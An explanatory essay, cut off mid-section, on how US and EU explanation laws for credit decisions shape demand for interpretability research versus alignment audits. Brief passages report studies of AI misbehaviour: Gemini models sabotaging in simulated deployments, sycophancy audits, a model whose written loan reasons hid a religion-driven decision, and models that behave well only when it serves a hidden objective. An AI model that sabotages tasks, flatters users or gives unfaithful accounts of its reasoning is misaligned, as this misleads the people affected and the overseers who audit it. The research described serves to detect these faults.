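# How legal explanation requirements shape demand for AI interpretability research

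## Kinds of explanation and who wants them

Several laws require organisations to document how their automated systems work or impose an *explanation duty*, a legal obligation to tell someone how or why an automated system produced a result. US lenders have such a duty when they refuse credit. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions about people, and the AI Act adds rules for systems in uses that it lists as high-risk. Newer laws put documentation duties on the developers of the most capable models. Computer scientists also study explanation, often for other reasons, such as finding out whether a model has come to pursue something its developer never intended. The legal and scientific work share a vocabulary, but money spent on one does not necessarily advance the other.

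Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications and refuses one. The applicant wants to know the main reasons and what to change before applying again. The loan officer wants to check that the model's recommendation was sound in this case. A regulator cares less about this applicant than about whether the model complies with the law across all applicants. The developer wants to find where the model is unsure or wrong to improve it.

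*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) matches needs of this kind to different methods. The officer might look at how the bank treated earlier applicants who resemble this one. The applicant needs an account of the features in their own profile. Someone responsible for the model's overall behaviour might study a simpler model that imitates the original. The paper calls an explanation of a single prediction *local* and a description of the entire model's behaviour *global*. An explanation that suits one reader can be useless to another. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) points out that telling an applicant the bank refused the loan because their credit score resembled someone else's might help an engineer but gives the applicant almost nothing.

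A *user-facing justification* is a short account of one decision, written for the person affected or the person using the system. In lending, the applicant and the loan officer both want one, while the regulator and the developer mostly need other kinds of explanation.

### The main methods

A *feature attribution* assigns each input a contribution to one output. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, gives the example of an applicant whose age of 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection.

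A *counterfactual explanation* states which change in the inputs would have led to a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example: a bank refused a loan to an applicant who earned £30,000 a year, but would have approved it if they had earned £45,000. The general form is that the model returned score *p* because certain variables had the values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, and would have returned *p*′ if their values had been *v*₁′, *v*₂′ and so on, with everything else constant. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. Several can be true of the same refusal, and they have different uses. Górski's applicant might learn that the bank would have approved someone aged 50 or younger. The applicant can't change their age, but this could support a complaint of age discrimination. It would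 be more practical to learn that cancelling some credit cards would reverse the decision.

When the model is complex, both of these are usually *post-hoc explanations*, meaning that a separate method computes them after training and they may only approximate the model. LIME, a widely used tool, fits a simpler model around the complex one and explains the simpler one.

A person can follow the working of an *inherently interpretable model* directly, without such help. One example is a small decision tree that refuses applicants whose debts exceed 40% of income and who missed a payment last year, and approves everyone else. Claims that larger models are inherently interpretable deserve some suspicion. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call inherent interpretability a claim that needs checking. Some researchers had described attention mechanisms, the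 parts of a language model that weight the words of its input, as inherently interpretable, but later experiments cast doubt on that.

*Mechanistic interpretability* is research that tries to identify the internal representations and computations by which a neural network produces its behaviour. Much explanation research is about why a model made one particular decision. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), mechanistic work is about how the model solves a whole class of problems. The review mentions a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Researchers understood only afterwards that the network used a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. A feature attribution for one of those sums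 would have shown that both numbers mattered, but not how the network combined them.

An *alignment audit* investigates whether a model has an objective its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an audit of its model Claude Opus 4 before release, which systematically investigated propensities including sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026), another example of such work, placed Gemini models in 17 simulated deployments that created an incentive for sabotage, and the models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. The researchers attributed many of those cases to overeagerness. Auditors can study behaviour alone or also examine a model's internals, so an audit may use mechanistic interpretability but does not depend on it. Either way, the auditor does not explain a decision to the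 person it affected.

### Convincing and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility, meaning how persuasive it is to readers, from its *faithfulness*, meaning how accurately it reflects what produced the model's output. They illustrate how widely the two can differ with an invented system that highlights words in a text to justify its answers. The system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system, because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, yet every highlight misreports what the model relied on. Readers cannot detect this by inspecting the highlights, because if they understood the model well enough to judge the explanation, they would not need one.

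In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications and write out their reasoning. They then made paired versions of each application that differed in one attribute. In one pair, adding a single sentence about religious affiliation changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. Neither answer cited religion. Both discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, but one treated it as an insurmountable concern and the other said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it. Each answer, read alone, looks like ordinary credit reasoning. Across the test, the model approved applicants with minority religious affiliations 3.7 percentage points more often, and only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped cited religion as a reason.

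The effect is small, the applications were artificial, and the paired versions may sometimes have differed in more than the intended attribute. The experiment also looked only at inputs and outputs, so it revealed a factor missing from the stated reasons but not the full process behind the decision. Even so, no loan officer could have found that factor by reading one answer closely, because finding it required comparing many paired applications.

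*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes the problem partly to language model training, which favours explanations that sound right. Faithfulness is also hard to measure, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and must rely on indirect tests, whose results can vary across tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that perfect faithfulness is achievable, because an explanation simpler than the model loses information and so will differ from the model on some inputs. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

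By that standard, a counterfactual answers a narrow question well. The bank can enter an income of £45,000, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. But a counterfactual can be entirely correct and still leave the model's mechanism unknown. Wachter and colleagues state explicitly that it describes how the decision depends on external facts and conveys nothing about the model's internal state.

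That may be all an applicant needs. Górski goes further and argues that technical explanations, even accurate ones, often obscure a decision's rationale for consumers. He wants the law to also require a legal justification that ties the outcome to norms the applicant can invoke. This is reasonable from the applicant's point of view, but a lender could write an excellent justification of this kind without learning anything new about its model.

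### What a model is trying to do

People who audit models often speak of what a model is "trying" to do. They mean its *objective*, which is what its behaviour is systematically directed at and may differ from what its developer intended. The phrase does not imply that the model has desires or awareness.

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, make this precise by defining an objective as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score between 0 and 1. A model becomes more verbose, for instance, if its responses score higher on verbosity as training proceeds. In one case study, they trained a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores responses during training, which its makers had designed to promote helpfulness. Their method compared responses from successive stages of training and looked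 for a few plainly worded objectives that together reproduced the reward. One representative run gave a weight of 0.35 to more specific practical advice, 0.27 to longer answers and 0.08 to greater permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts. The method is unreliable, however, and surfaced a misaligned objective in only 58.8% of 34 trials. It also recovers what training rewarded, which may differ slightly from what the model learned.

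Other researchers start from what a model does. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a grid towards a goal square. One version of the grid contained a key but no door for it to open. The model still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. Saying that the model has a pull towards keys summarises those moves and helps predict the next ones.

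Such descriptions are rarely unique. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) stress in *The Alignment Auditor* that many different objectives can explain the same observed behaviour. For example, one lending model might approve solvent applicants while another approves applications written the way solvent people write. The two would make the same decisions until an insolvent applicant wrote that way. Arghal and colleagues examine a system's internals as well as its behaviour because a system with the wrong objective might behave well whenever doing so serves that objective.

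Some doubt that there is any fact about what goals a model has. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a reported goal indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. If that is right, an alignment audit produces a description that fits the model well. That description would still be worth paying for if it predicted what the model will do in untested conditions.

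These questions barely arise for a traditional credit scorecard, which adds up points and compares the total with a cut-off. Suppose every applicant starts with 30 points, gains 2 for each year in the same job and loses 15 for each missed payment, and the bank approves anyone with 40 or more. An applicant with ten years in the job and one missed payment scores 35, and the bank refuses. The card gives both the attribution (the missed payment took off 15 points) and the counterfactual (without it, the applicant would have scored 50 and been approved). The bank chose what the card should predict, and the card only produces this number. It may still have serious faults, such as being unfair or using a postcode that stands in for race.

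Nobody writes down the rules that a general-purpose language model follows. Its developers design the training process and, as Sharkey and colleagues observe, do not need to understand the mechanisms that result. The same model may assess loans and write software, so a tendency that training instilled in one setting can appear in another that nobody tested.

### The claim under test

*Compliance-driven demand* is an organisation's spending on tools, staff or research to produce something the law requires. The claim is that this spending does little for audits of AI systems' objectives, because laws reward short justifications of single decisions.

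It has some initial support. Wachter and colleagues developed their proposal with the GDPR in mind, and they emphasise that a person can understand, contest or act on a decision without an explanation of the system's internal logic. The 2019 work on loan denials also began by studying what sort of explanations applicants find acceptable. Górski cites research that ranks law among the main reasons organisations adopt internal rules on explanation, but also a survey of AI in legal practice in which effectiveness mattered more than explanation. None of these sources shows where funding went.

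The claim is stronger if regulators and courts accept an attribution or a counterfactual without asking how faithful it is, and firms then buy that product and nothing more. It is stronger still if the tools they buy work only on small scoring models and can't help someone audit a language model. A law that made developers look for unintended objectives would count directly against the claim. So would spillover, where a lender's compliance budget pays for methods or expertise that auditors later use. There are hints of spillover in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), a study of banks and their supervisors. It describes a bank that had added an AI system to its consumer lending and considered the model's developers the most important audience for explanations. A developer investigating a model's errors does work closer to an auditor's than a clerk drafting refusal letters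 does.

A shortage of audits would be little evidence for the claim by itself. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) attributes the limited practical effect of interpretability research partly to publication standards that reward new methods over demonstrated uses, and partly to most methods requiring access to a model's internals, which companies often keep private. Either could limit audits even if no law required explanations. Audits that companies run voluntarily would not refute the claim, because it concerns only spending that results from laws. The claim is also weaker than saying that explanation duties take money away from audits, which would require evidence that the same budgets or researchers would otherwise have gone to auditing.

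## Reasons for credit denials in the United States

In 1976, long before US lenders used machine learning, Congress required them to give reasons for refusing credit. It added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 law that forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance or has exercised certain consumer rights. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, implements the Act through Regulation B, and section 1002.9 covers notices to applicants.

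An *adverse-action notice* is the statement a lender must give when it refuses credit or worsens its terms. Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to tell the applicant its decision. It must also give specific reasons or explain how to obtain them. It can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant's score was too low.

According to the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), Congress wanted these notices to discourage discrimination, since lenders would know they had to explain a refusal. It also wanted applicants to learn what to improve and to be able to correct mistakes, such as a debt that belongs to someone with a similar name. Preventing discrimination might require a lender to study its model as a whole, but each notice concerns only one decision.

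A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when a lender has relied on a credit report. The notices it requires tell consumers that negative information was the basis for the decision, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*. Severson & Werson's *FRB's Final Adverse Action Rules* (2011) lists what the notices must contain, including the credit score, the range of possible scores and up to four *key factors* that lowered the score.

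The key factors in an FCRA notice explain the applicant's credit score, whereas the reasons required by ECOA explain the lender's decision. Suppose high card balances lowered an applicant's score, but the lender refused the loan because the applicant earned too little. The FCRA notice would mention card balances, and the ECOA notice would have to mention income. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on Regulation B, confirms that a lender does not satisfy ECOA by listing the key factors.

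### What the reasons must contain

Regulation B does not require a specific number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not need to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If it denies credit to someone who moved recently, it may give the reason as "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short.

The commentary is stricter about accuracy. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even though the applicant may not see what it has to do with repayment. If an employee made the decision, the reasons must come from what that employee reviewed. If the lender first scores applications and an employee then reviews those that pass,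 the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed.

The accuracy rule requires a limited form of faithfulness. In an experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, a model's written reasons discussed debt when a sentence about religion had changed the decision. A lender that copied those reasons into a notice would break the accuracy rule as well as discriminate. But the notice only has to identify correctly which factors mattered most. It can omit their direction, their size and how they interacted, so it resembles a feature attribution without the numbers.

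### Choosing the reasons

Suppose a lender uses this scorecard:

Score = 600 + 2 × income (in thousands of dollars) − card utilisation (%) − 30 × missed payments

Card utilisation is the share of their credit limit that an applicant has used. An applicant who earns $40,000, has used 70% of their limit and has missed one payment scores 600 + 80 − 70 − 30 = 580. The pass mark is 620, so the lender refuses the application.

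To decide which factors hurt most, the lender has to compare the applicant with someone else. The CFPB gives two acceptable comparisons. The lender can use average figures for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or average figures for all applicants. Suppose these averages are as follows:

| Input | This applicant | Applicants who just passed | Points lost against them | All applicants | Points lost against them |
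|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 45 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| Card utilisation (%) | 70 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 0.5 | 15 |

If the lender compares this applicant with applicants who just passed, card utilisation ranks as the main problem and income ranks last. The order reverses if the lender uses all applicants for the comparison. Both rankings are accurate, and the lender may use either comparison, or any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of one of them.

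A lender that uses three inputs could list them all in the notice, but one that uses hundreds leaves most of them out. The choice of comparison may then determine whether an applicant is told about their card debt.

The applicant cannot learn from either ranking how to pass. If they reduced their utilisation to 40%, the average for people who narrowly passed, they would score 610 and still fail. They would pass with a utilisation of 30% or an income of $60,000. Statements of what would change the decision are called counterfactual explanations, and Regulation B does not require creditors to give them.

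### When the points do not add up

The calculation is easy because each input in the scorecard has its own separate effect. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one input depends on the others. A common way to divide the result among the inputs is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains of a group among its members. The value for input *i* is:

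φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that does not contain *i*, and *n* is the total number of inputs. *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have values from the comparison group. The right-hand bracket is the change in average output when input *i* switches to the applicant's value. The fraction weights these changes so that φᵢ is the average change over every order in which the inputs could switch.

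Suppose the lender now deducts another 20 points from anyone who has used more than 60% of their limit and has missed at least one payment. The applicant's score falls to 560. For simplicity, compare them with one imaginary person who has the average figures of those who just passed and so scores 635. The calculation replaces this person's figures with the applicant's one at a time, in every possible order. Replacing utilisation before missed payments lowers the score by 30 points, because the extra penalty does not yet apply. Replacing it afterwards lowers the score by 50. Each happens in half of the possible orders, so the Shapley value of utilisation is −40. The same calculation gives −25 for missed payments and −10 for income, and the three values add up to the full 75-point gap.

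The method divides the penalty equally between two inputs, although neither would have triggered it alone. If the applicant reduced their utilisation from 70% to 60%, they would gain 30 points, 20 of them because the penalty would no longer apply. The applicant could not learn this from a notice that said "card utilisation".

Shapley values also depend on the comparison group. For the original scorecard, they equal the points lost in the table with a minus sign, so the two groups still produce opposite rankings. Shapley values are also harder to compute for models with more inputs, because the number of possible sets of inputs grows from eight with three inputs to more than a million with twenty. Software therefore uses sampling, or shortcuts that work only for particular types of model, such as decision trees. Other attribution methods may rank the same inputs differently.

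### Models the lender cannot explain

In 2022 the CFPB stated in Circular 2022-03 that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, even if their models are too complex for them to identify those reasons. A lender that cannot do so with a given model may not use that model. The CFPB added that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence.

An endnote to the circular addresses post-hoc explanations. Because these only approximate the model, lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, which the CFPB warned might be impossible for less interpretable models. The endnote does not name a test or say how accurate an approximation must be, but under it lenders cannot treat an explanation tool's output as correct just because it looks reasonable.

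In Circular 2023-03, issued in September 2023, the CFPB explained that a lender may not tick the nearest item on the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms if that item does not reflect the real reason for its decision. For example, if a model rejected an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be good enough. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped or what they bought, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The CFPB asked for more specific reasons but did not ask lenders to explain how their models worked.

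In May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents. National Mortgage Professional's *Governing AI Post Reg B World* nonetheless describes the bureau's adverse-action guidance on AI as still applying in 2026. Either way, lenders must still give accurate reasons under ECOA, Regulation B and the official commentary, because the circulars interpreted existing law and did not create duties. The commentary doesn't mention post-hoc explanations, however, so without the circular a lender would have to infer from the general accuracy rule that it should validate them.

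### Testing the tools and constraining the models

FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, worked with Stanford researchers to find out whether explanation tools were accurate enough for these notices. They tested tools from seven companies, along with open-source methods, on underwriting models of varying complexity built from credit-bureau data. They published their main results in 2022 and updated them in 2023.

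The researchers assessed fidelity, consistency and usability. Fidelity was whether the inputs a tool identified drove the model's predictions. One way to test this is to change those inputs and see whether the prediction changes more than it does after changes to other inputs. Consistency was whether different tools identified the same inputs. Usability was whether the results helped lenders meet their legal duties and helped applicants understand the decision.

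Some tools reliably found important inputs, even in complex models, but no tool was best in every test. The results depended heavily on how the lender chose and used the tool. The tools often disagreed, and the inputs they named did not necessarily show an applicant how to get approved. The tests covered software from several years ago and models that predict default from tables of credit data. They are good evidence that a lender can check an attribution against a model of this kind, but they don't show that the same tools would work on a language model.

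Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, who worked on the study, also wrote *Unpacking the Black Box* with Scott Nelson. The paper models a regulator that can learn only a limited amount about a lender's algorithm and has different aims from the lender. In the model, general-purpose explanations of the algorithm's average behaviour were usually an inefficient way to regulate it. Explanations that focused on the suspected conflict between the regulator's and lender's aims, such as over racial disparities in lending, worked better. On this account, a regulator has to know what kind of fault it is looking for before it can choose a useful explanation.

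Lenders can also avoid much of the problem by restricting the model from the start. A *monotonic constraint* forces the output to move in only one direction as an input rises. For example, the lender can require that higher card utilisation never improves a score, whatever the other inputs are. If utilisation then appears as a reason, the applicant can infer that theirs was too high. The credit bureau Equifax has marketed a neural network that has such constraints and returns reasons with its scores.

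These products are a clear example of an explanation requirement influencing model design. A lender that builds one has to decide how each input should affect the score and then constrain the model to match. The technique suits credit scoring because income and missed payments are separate numbers, each with an expected effect on the score. It has no obvious equivalent for a language model that reads an applicant's letter, because the meaning of each word depends on the words around it.

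### The 2026 rule and the search for fairer models

Besides requiring notices, ECOA gave lenders another reason to examine their models. For decades, Regulation B recognised *disparate impact*, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group. The old commentary, reproduced in the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, allowed such a practice only if it met a legitimate business need. Even then, the lender could be liable if a less harmful practice, known as a *less discriminatory alternative*, could reasonably have met that need just as well.

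Suppose a model approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. Analysts would look for the inputs that contribute most to the gap, then train many other versions of the model. They might drop some inputs, reduce the weight of others or penalise the gap during training. If one version approves 60% of white applicants and 52% of Black applicants, and predicts repayment almost as well, the lender has a less discriminatory alternative. FinRegLab and the Stanford researchers tested such searches too, and found that automated methods worked better than the older approach of removing individual inputs.

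The search resembles an alignment audit more than an adverse-action notice does. Analysts study the model's behaviour across all applicants to find a property that its developers may not have intended. The search is easier, though, because analysts know in advance which property to measure, while an alignment auditor may not know which objective to look for.

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule that removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B and took effect on 21 July. Neutral criteria are now unlawful only if a lender designed or applied them as proxies, intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group. A lender that unknowingly uses a model whose results differ widely by race would no longer violate the regulation.

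The legal dispute is mainly about what Congress wrote. The CFPB argues that ECOA lacks the language about effects that led the Supreme Court to recognise disparate impact under other statutes. NCLC responds that ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, a phrase the Court discussed favourably in its 1971 decision on employment discrimination. Congressional committee reports from the 1970s also refer to that decision. The CFPB acknowledges them but gives priority to the statute's text. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact.

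The rule leaves the notice requirement in section 1002.9 unchanged, while amending sections on discouraging applicants, evaluating applications, special credit programmes and self-testing. Its new commentary includes a reminder that lenders must send notices to people they reject from special programmes. NCLC, which opposes the rule, also lists adverse-action notices among the provisions that remain unchanged.

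There is some evidence that lenders have reduced their spending on model examination. On 27 May 2026, four organisations sued to overturn the rule in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Two of them, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair-lending analysis and allege that they lost work as lenders reduced or eliminated their demand for such services. BLDS provides statistical work, while SolasAI, whose software was among the tools in the FinRegLab study, helps companies detect and reduce bias in their models. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a non-profit organisation, argues that the rule removed lenders' main incentive to use the Alliance's platform for testing models and comparing alternatives.

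These allegations deserve caution because no court has tested them and the plaintiffs must show harm to sue. The rule may also not be the only cause. A White House order of April 2025 had already directed agencies to abandon disparate impact as far as the law allowed, and Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB put some of the changes into practice before finalising them. If the allegations are right, though, lenders cut back on examining their models while their duty to explain refusals stayed the same. That would mean liability for discriminatory results, rather than the duty to explain, had motivated the work they cut.

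Some of the old incentive remains because the Fair Housing Act still supports disparate-impact claims over mortgages, and several states have similar laws for other credit. In *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, Steptoe expects the legal risk to move from federal supervision to state enforcement and private lawsuits. The firm cites a Massachusetts settlement with a student lender that partly concerned AI models whose use could harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. A national lender may therefore keep searching for less discriminatory alternatives, particularly for mortgages.

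The lawsuits could restore federal liability, but slowly. The plaintiffs in the first case did not ask the court to suspend the rule, and written arguments are scheduled until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. Two other organisations filed a second lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). In November the CFPB asked the judge in the first case to uphold the rule (Perera, 2026, *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law*).

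Even if the plaintiffs win, lenders might not be liable for disparate impact in loans made in the meantime. ECOA protects lenders who follow an official CFPB regulation in good faith, including one that a court later strikes down. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* argues that if disparate-impact liability is revived, this defence could limit it to future conduct, although it is unclear what courts would accept as good faith. A lender that expects the defence to succeed has less reason to search for alternatives now.

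### Validation inside banks

Bank supervisors offer another reason to examine models, which is *model risk*, the possibility that a bank will lose money or make poor decisions because a model is wrong or because staff misuse it. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced the main US guidance, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

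The guidance describes validation as checking whether a model performs as expected and where it is unreliable. Reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and data to assess what the guidance calls its *conceptual soundness*. They compare its predictions with what later happened and keep monitoring it as customers and markets change. The reviewers should be independent of the developers, with enough expertise to criticise the model and enough authority to get it changed. The same principles apply to models that a bank buys from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

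The Federal Reserve also recognises that reviewers cannot always evaluate a model's theoretical construction, and suggests that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical for some models. In the scorecard example, a reviewer might check whether borrowers with high card utilisation default more often and whether the 20-point penalty improves predictions. For a neural network, they might use Shapley values to look for an input with an implausible effect. The same calculation could have produced the applicant's notice, but here the bank would use it to find errors across the portfolio.

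This comes closer to a requirement to understand models than anything in Regulation B's notice rules, but it is not a legal duty. The Federal Reserve states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. Banks have good commercial reasons to validate the models they use for lending decisions, so it is hard to know how much less validation they would do without the guidance.

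The new text also excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies describe these systems as too new and fast-changing to include, but expect banks to control them through general risk management. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, the agencies plan to request information about AI models, including these systems. The most developed US guidance on validating bank models currently does not cover the kind of model for which unintended objectives are the greatest concern.

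Other requirements cover some of the same subjects. If a lender's scoring system uses age as a predictor, Regulation B requires the system to be statistically sound and the lender to revalidate it periodically. The April 2026 rule kept that requirement. On 6 August 2026, Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, introduced its own framework for governing AI. National Mortgage Professional reports that some of the framework's expectations extend to lenders' vendors and subcontractors. A lender that sells loans to Fannie Mae may take the framework more seriously than guidance that no supervisor will enforce.

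### Colorado's new law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was broader and was meant to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, including lending. It would have required companies to run risk-management programmes, assess the impact of their systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The state repealed and replaced the Act in May 2026, a month before it was due to take effect.

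Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* explains that the new law omits all of those duties. The law focuses on telling consumers about automated technology that materially influences consequential decisions. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026), a company must notify consumers before it uses the technology and provide information within 30 days of an adverse outcome. In certain circumstances, it must also let them correct their data and obtain meaningful human review. It must keep compliance records for at least three years. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, and companies sometimes have 60 days to correct a violation first.

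The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. The Attorney General must adopt implementing rules before then. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office filed draft rules on 11 August 2026 and invited comments until 26 October, with a revised draft due in September.

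Colorado's legislature kept the requirement to give consumers an explanation but dropped the duties requiring companies to assess their systems more widely. This only partly supports the claim that explanation laws favour user-facing justifications. The abandoned assessments concerned discrimination, so a company could have completed them without looking for any other unintended objective.

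## The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation has applied across the European Union since May 2018. It covers almost any organisation that uses personal data, so its explanation duties apply well beyond lending. The regulation calls the person the data describe the *data subject*, and the organisation that decides why and how to use the data the *controller*. A bank that scores loan applicants is a controller, and so is a credit bureau that sells the bank information about them.

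Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A controller may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

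Three other articles require controllers to give people information about the processing of their data. Article 13 applies when a controller collects data from the person directly, Article 14 when it gets the data from someone else, and Article 15 when the person asks for access to the data it holds. For decisions under Article 22, all three require "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. Article 12 also requires the information to be concise, easy to understand and in plain language.

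None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation. That phrase comes from recital 71, whose safeguards for people subject to automated decisions include the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals are the numbered passages that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals do not create binding duties by themselves.

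### The dispute over a right to explanation

In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016), Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the GDPR would in effect let people demand an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions. People could then find out which inputs mattered most, or whether the model was less likely to recommend loans for minority applicants.

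Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in a 2017 paper, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, that the GDPR gives people only a more limited right to be informed. The European Parliament had wanted a right to explanation in one of the articles, they noted, but the final text mentions it only in a recital. They also distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it reached a particular decision. Controllers must provide the information in Articles 13 and 14 around the time they obtain the data, usually before any decision is made, so it can only concern the system in general. Article 15 repeats the same wording and refers to "envisaged" consequences, which suggested to them that it also covers only the system in general.

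Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that information is meaningful only if it helps the person exercise their other rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation were so separate. If someone knows how a system turns inputs into outputs, and knows their own inputs, they can usually work out why it reached its decision. In the US scorecard example, an applicant who has the formula can calculate their own score of 580.

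The dispute mattered to anyone selling explanation tools. On Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's reading, a bank could send everyone the same general description of its scoring system, while on Selbst and Powles's reading it needed a way to explain individual results.

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo et al., 2025) notes that neither the GDPR nor the guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities specify what an explanation must contain or what form it must take. Under the guidelines, a lender relying on a credit score must be able to explain the score and its rationale. But in their example, the lender also tells applicants that scoring helps it make fair and responsible decisions and that it regularly tests its methods. These assurances would not tell applicants why they were rejected. France and Hungary went further than the GDPR's articles and wrote an explicit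 right to explanation into national law.

### How credit scores became decisions

Article 22 had another apparent gap. In consumer lending, a credit bureau often calculates the score and a separate lender refuses the loan. The lender may not know how the bureau produced the score, and the bureau could say that it had not made the decision.

A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, supplied a negative score for her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual inputs and their weights as a trade secret. It maintained that its clients made the actual decisions.

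The EU's Court of Justice rejected that defence on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if another company "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court reasoned that people would otherwise lose their protection whenever companies divided the work, because the bureau would not owe them an explanation and the lender usually would not have the information to give one.

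The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judgment is less clear about lenders that treat the score as one piece of evidence among several. If an employee actually reconsiders each case, Article 22 may not apply. However, Article 86 of the AI Act provides a separate right to explanation that can cover decisions people make with a system's help.

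### A phone contract for €10 a month

The SCHUFA judgment established who owed the information but not what it had to contain. An Austrian court had already asked the Court of Justice of the EU about this, and it kept its questions open after SCHUFA because they remained unanswered. That case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22), arose from a dispute over a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

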